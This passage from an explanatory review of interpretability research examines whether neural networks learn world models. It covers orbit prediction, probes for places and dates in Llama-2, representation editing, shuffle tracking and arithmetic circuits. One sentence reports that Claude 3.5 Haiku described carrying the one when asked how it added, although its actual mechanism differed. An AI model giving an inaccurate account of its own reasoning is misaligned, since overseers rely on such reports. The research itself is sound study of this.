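A planet's orbit can be described compactly by four numbers (a, e, ω and the planet's place on the ellipse) or by a position and a velocity in the plane. Both descriptions determine the same future, as long as GM is fixed. Two networks that use different descriptions could therefore map the same histories to the same state but differ in which new tasks they learn easily. Force is a simple function of position, while the length of the orbit is simple to compute from the ellipse. A network that represents the ellipse can therefore fail Vafa's force test without being a bag of heuristics.

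Liu draws a similar lesson in a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026). People can catch a ball by extrapolating its path without solving Newton's equations, and several world models may predict equally well when there is only one kind of task. The original training data could not have favoured Newton's laws by much, because the simulation ignored the pull between planets and computed each path from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse.

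The experiments do not establish the post's claim that Vafa's transformer was learning Kepler's laws. The ellipses appeared in the new networks, which used continuous coordinates. In the original network, Liu and colleagues examined only the map of the bins and found it poor.

### How far the reply goes

In their reply, Liu and colleagues report that Newton's law appeared only after they restricted the network's memory; repairing the map was not enough. The restriction made long forecasts less accurate, because a fit to fewer points is more sensitive to noise. They also acknowledge that they used a single time step. The networks do not output a law, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes can find only quantities that researchers already have in mind.

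These probes address only the first of the four questions about world models. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force or the ellipse to see whether the predictions changed, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning tests. A high R² is also easy to reach here, since each network scored about 0.9 even on the quantities it supposedly did not use. A score of 0.9 alone therefore would not show that a network represents either account, but the contrast between 0.9 and 0.999 is informative because the unexplained variation differs by a factor of about 100.

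Their orbits were also simpler, with one planet and GM always equal to 1. In the original data the star's mass varied, and two positions aren't enough to determine it. A network needs at least a third to measure how sharply the path bends. With 7,000 bins, even three are often too few. For a planet like the Earth, the bend over one week is about 0.0145 AU, almost exactly the width of one bin. At 10 AU from the Sun it is only a hundredth of a bin. The data format therefore favours fitting a long curve, because rounding hides the effect of the force over short intervals and the network has to combine many positions.

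In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but changed other parts of the training. Their data resembled the two-body version of the original experiment. In one variant, the network was also trained to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, this cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². A control trained to predict a physical quantity that is not conserved had a higher average error, but the angular momentum version beat it in only three of the five runs.

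Another variant predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, with an extra training objective that rewarded it for making its activations change predictably as the planet moved. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the average cosine between predicted and true force directions (1 means the right direction) was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network. If every prediction were off by the same angle, those figures would correspond to errors of about 57 and 70 degrees. The variant's predicted forces were still far from Newton's law, and this comparison used only one pretraining run.

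More accurate forecasts did not always follow the laws of physics more closely. A version that computed interactions between pairs of bodies made the most accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions, but its angular momentum drifted more than that of a simpler version with larger forecast errors.

### Architecture, data and scale

Teoh and colleagues give a general reason why a transformer may not learn a compact state. Unlike a recurrent network, it can look up earlier tokens, so next-token training does not require it to keep a complete summary at each step. This fits the lattice results, where the transformer did worst, and the effect of memory in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It fits the Othello results less well, because the pretrained transformer had the highest R-IB of the five networks.

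A transformer doesn't always need a short memory to learn a compact method. The research institute IAIFI describes a transformer trained on a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Its activations encode the matrix exponential, which physicists use as a standard way to calculate position and velocity after any length of time, and the researchers' tests indicate that the model uses this encoding to produce its output. An oscillator is simpler than an orbit because its next position and velocity are each a weighted sum of the current ones.

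According to the plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for the ICML conference, the key is a few simple assumptions rather than more data or larger models. The evidence supports part of this claim. A network with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, failed to learn forces. After changing the format and the memory, Liu and colleagues could read forces almost perfectly from networks trained on far less data. But no one has trained much larger networks on the original data, and the successful networks also had an easier problem. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a benchmark of larger physics models, found that generalisation depends heavily on training data, model size and architecture.

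The assumptions also rely on prior knowledge of the law. Researchers chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that position and velocity determine future motion, and two positions are exactly enough to supply both. Liu suggests two less restrictive changes. The first is to limit some attention heads to a short range and let the others attend further back. The second is to train on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where no ellipse fits and a network can benefit from learning a law that covers every case.

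## Places and dates inside language models

Large language models learn from ordinary text about the real world. Linear probes on their activations can recover a city's rough location or the period in which a person lived. Much of this information is already present in simple statistics about which words appear together, and the evidence that the models use it is patchy. The information also consists mostly of fixed facts, unlike a chess position, which changes with every move.

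### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places, people, works and news headlines through each model and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They put these vectors in a table A and the true coordinates or dates in a table Y, then fitted a linear probe:

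W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ keeps the weights small so that the probe fits less noise. The last three columns give R² on new names, from a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Names | Probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
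| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The linear probes' accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons improved R² by at most 0.02 and sometimes did worse, so the linear probes missed little. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place name barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the models retrieve a location whether or not they are asked for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably less accurate.

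Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They "conjecture, but do not show" that a fuller causal model uses these ingredients for prediction.

### Coordinates or country labels

A probe could reach these scores even if a network stored no coordinates. Suppose the network has only one direction per country. The probe can weight each direction by that country's average coordinates, which would put Lyon and Brest at the same point in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves, and Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well such a scheme would work. Predicting each place's coordinates from its country's average gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes achieved.

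To test whether the model represents more than labels, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Holding out boroughs of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call the country result weak evidence for real coordinates, because the network might also have labels for larger regions that cut across borders.

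Barenholtz held out whole continents, and the probes on Llama-2-7B did worse than guessing the average coordinates. This test is severe because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate across half the globe. If the activations follow a curve, a linear probe could fail even if the model's map is accurate.

The US dataset is better evidence of finer detail, because all its places are in one country and the 7B model's probe still reached 0.799. State labels could account for part of that score. Barenholtz did not analyse the US dataset, but found that a probe trained on the whole world ordered places within a country poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. Those figures understate what the activations contain, because differences between countries dominate the fit. When Barenholtz removed everything a country label could predict and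 trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

### What word statistics already contain

Neighbouring places share a climate, a language and local news, so writers describe them in similar words. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the hypothesis that "cities that are located together are debated together" on the 50 largest US cities. They counted how often each word occurred in each newspaper paragraph, compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word, and arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar numbers lay close together. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The highest correlation explains only 28% of the variation, but the method used no neural network and no probe trained on coordinates.

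The spelling of a name can also give away its location. Garg trained classifiers on runs of two to four letters from each name in Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets and used their R² as a floor:

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Share of the gap recovered, 7B | Share of the gap recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | below the floor | 4% |
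| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

The world and US results hold up well under this control, but the New York results do not, because borough names and street numbers in the text predict location about as well as the activations do. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form detailed maps of single cities, but the 70B model's advantage on New York could come from better use of these text clues.

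Spelling is a weak baseline because it includes no knowledge of the world. Barenholtz used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words around it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name ignores context and word order. Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places called London have different vectors. The table covers names that have an article vector.

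| Representation | R² latitude / longitude | Median error | R² year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The fixed article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on years of death and match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates. The comparison favours the article vectors because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for each name, which a language model has to work out, and because the vectors come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place data. Pythia's typical error is also half that of the article vectors, even though their R² is the same.

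To see what the probes might be picking up, Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were closest to those of place names at each edge of the map. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closest to eastern places, American universities to western ones, and "dengue" to southern ones. Thousands of such associations together narrow down a place's location, even though no single word specifies its coordinates.

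The historical figures are a poor test of how precisely a model represents dates. They span nearly 2,800 years, so knowing only the century of each person's death gives an R² of almost 1. Songs, films and books are a better test because their dates all fall between 1950 and 2020. On these, the 70B model's probe reached an R² of 0.885, compared with a spelling floor of 0.16. Barenholtz's word vectors have not been tried on this dataset and might raise that floor.

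### How co-occurrence produces circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived these shapes mathematically. Their starting point is how much more often two words i and j appear near each other than chance would predict:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Word embeddings compress this table. Suppose that for two months the entry depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the components of any such table are waves. A month t, numbered from 1 to 12, gets the coordinates

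a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …

The first two trace a circle. If the association between months fades exponentially with the gap between them, the sizes of the waves are proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly it fades. The first wave is the largest, so the circle dominates and the faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, and the same reasoning gives them an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that association depends only on distance and computed the largest components numerically. These varied slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings and in a language model's activations.

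On this account, a linear probe can recover latitude even if the model has no dedicated direction for it, because the probe can add up waves of different lengths to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. The theory predicts that a probe using r components has a squared error proportional to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, so halving it takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few components were enough to rank places and dates roughly, but accurate values needed many more.

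Names do not have to occur together for their embeddings to form an ordered structure. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle in calendar order. The months' associations with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to restore the circle.

The theory weakens the contrast between surface statistics and a model of the world. Twelve positions on a circle, one for each month, and one rule for how association fades with distance can replace a table of 144 entries. The statistics therefore have a compact description, and a network that compresses them will tend to learn it. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but a language model also uses context. For example, the months formed a clearer circle in later layers when a prompt showed that "May" meant the month.

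### Is longitude a circle?

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (September 2026) looked for these signals in models that turn a text into a single vector. They chose a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between their vectors to get an axis, and scored every other vector by its cosine similarity to that axis. With only two pairs of places, the scores from one Google model had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Longitude wraps around, however, so a scale from −180° to 180° puts Auckland and Honolulu at opposite ends although both are in the Pacific.

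They then divided a set of populated places into three stretches and compared the order of the scores in each with the true order, using Kendall's τ (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The value of τ was 0.79 from Manhattan east to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan.

A straight scale should fail on the last stretch. An axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would run backwards along it, putting Auckland before Tokyo and Honolulu beyond Manhattan. The high score is therefore evidence against a straight scale, but it doesn't establish a circle. An open curve could give the same order, and so could a ranking of places by how American their associations are. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may represent longitude as a circle, and they had not yet tried a circular projection. A direct test would train linear probes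 for a place's position on a globe,

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

where φ is latitude and λ is longitude, and check whether they work equally well on both sides of the date line.

In the same study, a time axis tested on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025 ordered the days between its starting examples well, but did not extend reliably to earlier or later dates. The researchers attribute the ordering to gradual changes in what the news was about, and do not think they found a universal direction for time. The waves described by Karkada and colleagues would produce the same pattern, because a sum of waves fitted to a straight line over one interval bends away from that line outside the interval.

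### Editing places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in directions similar to those their probes had found. They did not edit the probe directions themselves. The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed this activation at different values, the model's prediction for the release decade of a famous song, film or book changed. This shows that the neuron affects predicted dates, although they tested only three examples.

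Their results for space are harder to interpret. They set one "space neuron" to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's next-token prediction worsened most. All ten were about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna or the average temperature in January. A neuron that tracked climate would also vary with latitude, so this one may not represent location itself. In the passages most affected by zeroing another neuron, the next word was often "Europe".

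In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited coordinates in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used the gradient method that Li and colleagues had applied to Othello boards to move a city's activations towards or away from its true coordinates. The model had to complete a sentence that named the city's country. Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero.

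The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because moving the activations 80 steps away from the right reading might damage them in many ways. Redirecting an answer is a stricter test. Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and passed them to a separate classifier that named the country. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also argues that such edits should be scored by how probable the model makes each answer, not by geographical truth.

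Editing a model's internal representation of dates has changed its answers more clearly. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) fitted probes to the answers that Llama-2-13B gave, whether or not they were true. Between two and six of the 5,120 dimensions held nearly all the readable information about a property such as birth year, latitude or population. They then added one of these directions to the activations at different strengths. Without an edit, the model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Edits in one direction moved the answer through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and edits in the opposite direction moved it back to 1880.

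The model's answers depend on these directions, but editing along them gives only coarse control. The answer often stayed the same over a range of edit strengths and then jumped. Along another direction, it fell to 1619 and then went back up to 1888 as the edit grew stronger. For the German town of Zittau, strong edits raised the model's population figure from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

Later work found that single years are hard to set this way. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used transcoders, sparse networks that approximate a model's MLPs, and found about 40 features for each year from 2020 to 2024. Amplifying a year's features shifted probabilities by only 0.002 to 0.011, while switching features off had stronger effects. As in Chen and colleagues' work on cities, it was easier to damage an answer than to steer it.

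### What a map compresses

A map is a compact description of how places relate to one another. The 39,585 places in the world dataset have about 783 million distances between them, but one formula for distance on a sphere can calculate them all from 79,170 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each place. Directions between places can be calculated from the same numbers.

The list itself is much harder to shorten. No rule generates the coordinates of Lyon the way one line generates all 960 patterns that make a move legal in Othello. Knowing the country removes 96% of the variation in latitude, which cuts the typical error to about a fifth and saves roughly log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per place at a given precision. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the models use something similar, a mesh with finer reference points inside coarser ones, but each place would still need its own entry. So although the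 probe reads the 70B model's map with only 16,384 weights, most of the map is in the much larger set of weights that turn names into activations.

A network benefits from this compression only if it computes the relations between places from their positions. If it stores "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is south of Paris" as separate facts, a probe may still find coordinates, but they would be a by-product. Researchers could test this by changing the model's stored position for Lyon to one in Poland and checking whether its answers about Lyon's country, neighbours, time zone and distance from Paris all change together. Chen and colleagues checked only the answer about the country.

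The most compact way to represent facts that change over time would be to add one vector for the year to one for the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) tested this in four models, using questions whose answer depends on a year in the prompt, such as "Who was president of France in 2010?" Copying the activations at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another moved the prediction towards the first year's answer and hardly affected the answers for other years. A shared vector for the year, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect, and the rest was specific to the subject. Some of this specificity is unavoidable, since no general rule turns a year into the name of a president.

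### A stored map and a changing situation

The latitude of Lyon stays the same throughout a text, unlike the board in Othello-GPT, which changes with each move. A model can therefore retrieve the latitude from the city's name without any rule for how one state leads to the next. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their representations are not a dynamic causal world model. To follow a story about someone flying from Lyon to Nairobi, a model would need both a map and a record of where the traveller is now.

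Some models represent positions that exist only in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a linear representation of the relative positions of objects in a described scene. Editing this representation changed the model's answers for some relations, but succeeded in only 5 of 100 cases for "behind". The prompt describes each layout only once, so even successful edits do not test whether the model updates the representation as objects move.

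The current date is a simple fact that a model should be able to update. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year models treat as current. They asked models directly, and they inferred the year from verb tense, since a model should use the past tense for past years and the future tense for future ones. Both estimates were within a year of the cutoff for the models' later training data, so the two methods seemed to agree.

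The year a model gives when asked directly and the year its verb tenses imply responded differently when researchers tried to change them. Stating a new year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of 351 attempts, but changed the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on a shifted year moved the implied year to the target in one model out of eight. Editing the weights could change either year without changing the other. If a model kept a single record of the date, its verb tenses would have changed along with its answer. The researchers conclude that the two depend on different mechanisms, one learned mainly from ordinary text and the other from later training.

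## How language models track shuffled objects and add numbers

There is a short, exact procedure for tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups as someone swaps them, and another for adding two numbers. Researchers have examined how language models do both tasks internally. Small models trained to track shuffled objects learn something close to an exact procedure. For addition, one group found a bag of heuristics and another found rotation around circles. Later work suggests that many of the same neurons fit both descriptions.

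### Combining shuffles in pairs

In a permutation task, a model reads a list of shuffles and has to give the order of the objects after each one. Five objects have 120 possible orders. The task matters more broadly because David Barrington proved in 1986 that many other tracking problems, including the simulation of any finite automaton, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects.

A transformer can track shuffled objects by combining the shuffles themselves. Two shuffles in a row always amount to a single shuffle, and it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that this method needs far fewer layers than there are shuffles. Updating the order after every shuffle would take a layer for each one, the same difficulty that rules out replaying an Othello game move by move.

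Suppose four cups stand in positions 1 to 4. A shuffle can be written as four digits that give the new positions of the cups from positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Swapping 1 with 2 and then 2 with 3 sends the first cup to position 3, the second to 1 and the third to 2, which gives 3124. Eight swaps then take three rounds:

| Round | Shuffles remaining |
|---|---|
| Start | 1↔2, 2↔3, 3↔4, 1↔3, 2↔4, 1↔2, 1↔4, 1↔3 |
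| 1 | 3124, 3241, 2431, 4213 |
| 2 | 4321, 2314 |
| 3 | 4132 |

A ball that starts in position 1 ends in position 4, and following the eight swaps one at a time gives the same answer. Each round halves the number of shuffles, so T shuffles need about log₂ T rounds, or seven for 100 shuffles. In a transformer, an attention head can fetch the result for the preceding block, and an MLP can combine it with the current block's result.

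Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer can tell whether a switch is on or off after many flips by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers of a slightly modified transformer can track an agent on a row of squares of any length, where a step into a wall has no effect. The network locates the last time the agent touched a wall and adds up the steps since then. The researchers also found attention heads in trained models that detect when the agent touches a wall. Shuffles of five objects have no such fixed-depth solution if, as theorists expect, two classes of parallel circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer can simulate a chain of automata that take input from one another by stacking the blocks of layers that simulate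 each automaton.

These proofs show what a transformer could compute, but not what it learns in training. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best run was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The models saw at most a million sequences, far too few for them to memorise the task.

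The models did much worse on unfamiliar sequences. Those trained on the switch made errors when flips were much more or less common than in training, and when sequences were longer. They probably counted the flips correctly but had learned which totals are odd only for totals that appeared in training. An LSTM, which updates a running state, made no such errors. A transformer could match the LSTM when trained to write out each intermediate state and to concentrate on recent tokens, which let it make one update per token.

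### Two procedures for the same task

Liu and colleagues did not establish which shortcut their models had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated this question in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They trained the models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles, with either three or five objects, and found that nearly all the models learned one of two procedures.

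The first is the pairwise method in the table, called the associative algorithm. The second starts with parity. Every shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a chain's parity depends only on how many odd shuffles it contains. The example above has eight swaps, so its result must be even. This rules out 12 of the 24 possible orders before the network tracks any cups. The models that use this method compute parity in their early layers, then narrow down the remaining orders by combining shuffles in pairs.

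To tell the procedures apart, Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. During the second run, they restored the first run's activations at one layer, for every token up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model updated the order one shuffle at a time, the restored stretch would have to grow by one token per layer. If it combined shuffles in pairs, the stretch would have to double with each layer, because information about the first shuffle would move forward in jumps that doubled in length. They found that the required stretch doubled. Consistent with this, linear probes at each further layer gave the correct order for sequences about twice as long.

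In the parity models, the same test had an extra stage in which restoring the middle layers brought back part of the original answer but left its parity wrong, because the network had already computed parity and passed it on. Some early attention heads in these models attended mainly to odd shuffles. In a model trained on three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the corresponding associative model did so at more than about 3%.

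The parity shortcut is always correct but leaves half the possible orders open, whereas Othello-GPT's local rules sometimes give wrong answers. The parity models' weakness is in the second stage. Li and colleagues found that these models could track parity over longer sequences than they could track the full order, and that the associative models generally handled longer sequences than the parity models did. Both kinds failed abruptly at some length, often close to that of the longest training sequences. Lack of depth doesn't explain the associative models' failure, because 12 layers, each doubling the number of shuffles covered, could in principle handle 4,096. These models seem to have learned a short procedure that works only over a limited range of lengths.

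The order of the training data alone could determine which procedure a model learned. Model size made little difference, but architecture and earlier training mattered more. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text usually learned the associative procedure, while those that started from random weights usually learned the one that relies on parity. A compact account of one network may therefore be wrong for another with the same design and nearly the same accuracy.

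The account also describes which shuffles a layer combines without explaining how the layer works out the result. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways to combine two shuffles. The MLPs might compute the results by a rule or store many of them separately. Li and colleagues caution that their tests give necessary but not sufficient evidence for each procedure. They also leave open whether models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary language.

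### Addition as a bag of heuristics

The language models in the best-known studies of addition learned to add from general text, without being trained specifically for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether these models had learned an algorithm or memorised answers, and concluded that they had done neither.

The researchers mainly studied Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 999 as one token. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers kept only this circuit and replaced everything else with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the correct answer's score.

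About 200 neurons in each of those MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons fired for every pair of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it leaves a particular remainder when divided, or when its digits match a template such as "5 in the tens place". An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

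Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. The model often still found the answer because other rules supported it. Removing neurons chosen to match each problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules appeared gradually during that model's training, with no sign of the abrupt change seen in grokking.

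On average, more neurons matched the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than those it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

The 3,200 important neurons are a much shorter description of addition than a table of answers, but a much longer one than the method children learn at school. The study used sums of two numbers from 0 to 300. There are 90,601 of these, or roughly 28 for every important neuron.

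### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent the numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that the activations for a number a from 0 to 99 lie close to

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. The first term places numbers along a line and each pair of waves places them on a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 share one point. A regular helix has one circle and one line, and this version has four circles that share a line.

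The formula describes each number with nine quantities, including the period-2 sine, which is always zero. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored the original. Restoring its actual activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while restoring a fit with nine powers of the number raised it by only 3.09.

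On this account, the model adds by rotating. Each number is an angle on every circle, and adding the angles gives the position of the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. They suspect that the network uses identities such as

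cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they did not find where it computes these products.

### Working out 36 + 59

Each circle turns the sum into a small problem of its own:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

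The last circle would be enough only if the network could read it exactly, because neighbouring numbers on it are just 3.6° apart. An error of up to 10° would leave every number from 93 to 97 possible, and the smaller circles identify the right one. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that this is why models keep several circles.

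In the heuristic account, different neurons add support for different sets of answers. Suppose one group supports results from 80 to 110, another supports results that end in 5, and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first two groups both support 85, 95 and 105, but only 95 has the support of all three. These rules are illustrative, but Nikankin and colleagues found rules of each type.

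Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes 36 + 59. They approximated its computation with sparse features and followed which features fed into which. One path estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to one for sums near 92. A parallel path computes the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for sums that end in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

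Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the digit-pair feature outside arithmetic. For instance, the feature is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, however, the model described carrying the one, which is not the mechanism it had used.

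### Where the descriptions agree

A rule about results can also be a reading of a circle. Consider a neuron whose input is

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10)

This equals 1 when the sum ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only for sums ending in 5. It can be described as a last-digit rule, based on its activity, or as a detector for one point on the period-10 circle, based on its input. A neuron that uses a wave of period 100 centred on 95, with a threshold just below 0.59, fires for sums between 80 and 110. It also fires for sums around 195, so the network needs the straight part of the helix to separate the two ranges.

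The rough path and the digit path in Claude also fit this picture, since the large circle gives an approximate total and the small circles give the last digit. So much of the apparent conflict is about what counts as an algorithm. The same question arose with parallel addition of binary numbers, where 36 separate carry conditions together amount to the ordinary method.

Some differences between the accounts are real. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for remainders that have no circle in the helix, such as one for subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and they regard waves as only part of the mechanism. The digit-pair feature is also more specific than a position on a circle, since a neuron that depended only on the sum would respond to 7 + 8 as well as 6 + 9. A table of digit pairs needs 55 entries even if order doesn't matter. Claude may use such a table, but the study's sparse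 features tend to capture patterns that occur on few inputs, so they might instead have divided one smooth computation into many pieces.

If the model adds by rotation, changing the angles on a few circles should move the answer to a chosen number, and the same neurons should handle other kinds of sums. There is no reason to expect either result if the neurons are unrelated rules.

### August plus six

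Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though language models place the months on a circle, so it could have answered by moving six steps around it.

The researchers showed this by copying activations from month questions into ordinary sums. The model then gave the predicted number, such as 14 for the August question, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. That figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, an error that a circle of period 100 would be expected to produce. The copied activations produced the correct sum 63% of the time even for month questions the model had answered wrongly, so many of its errors must come from turning the sum back into a month.

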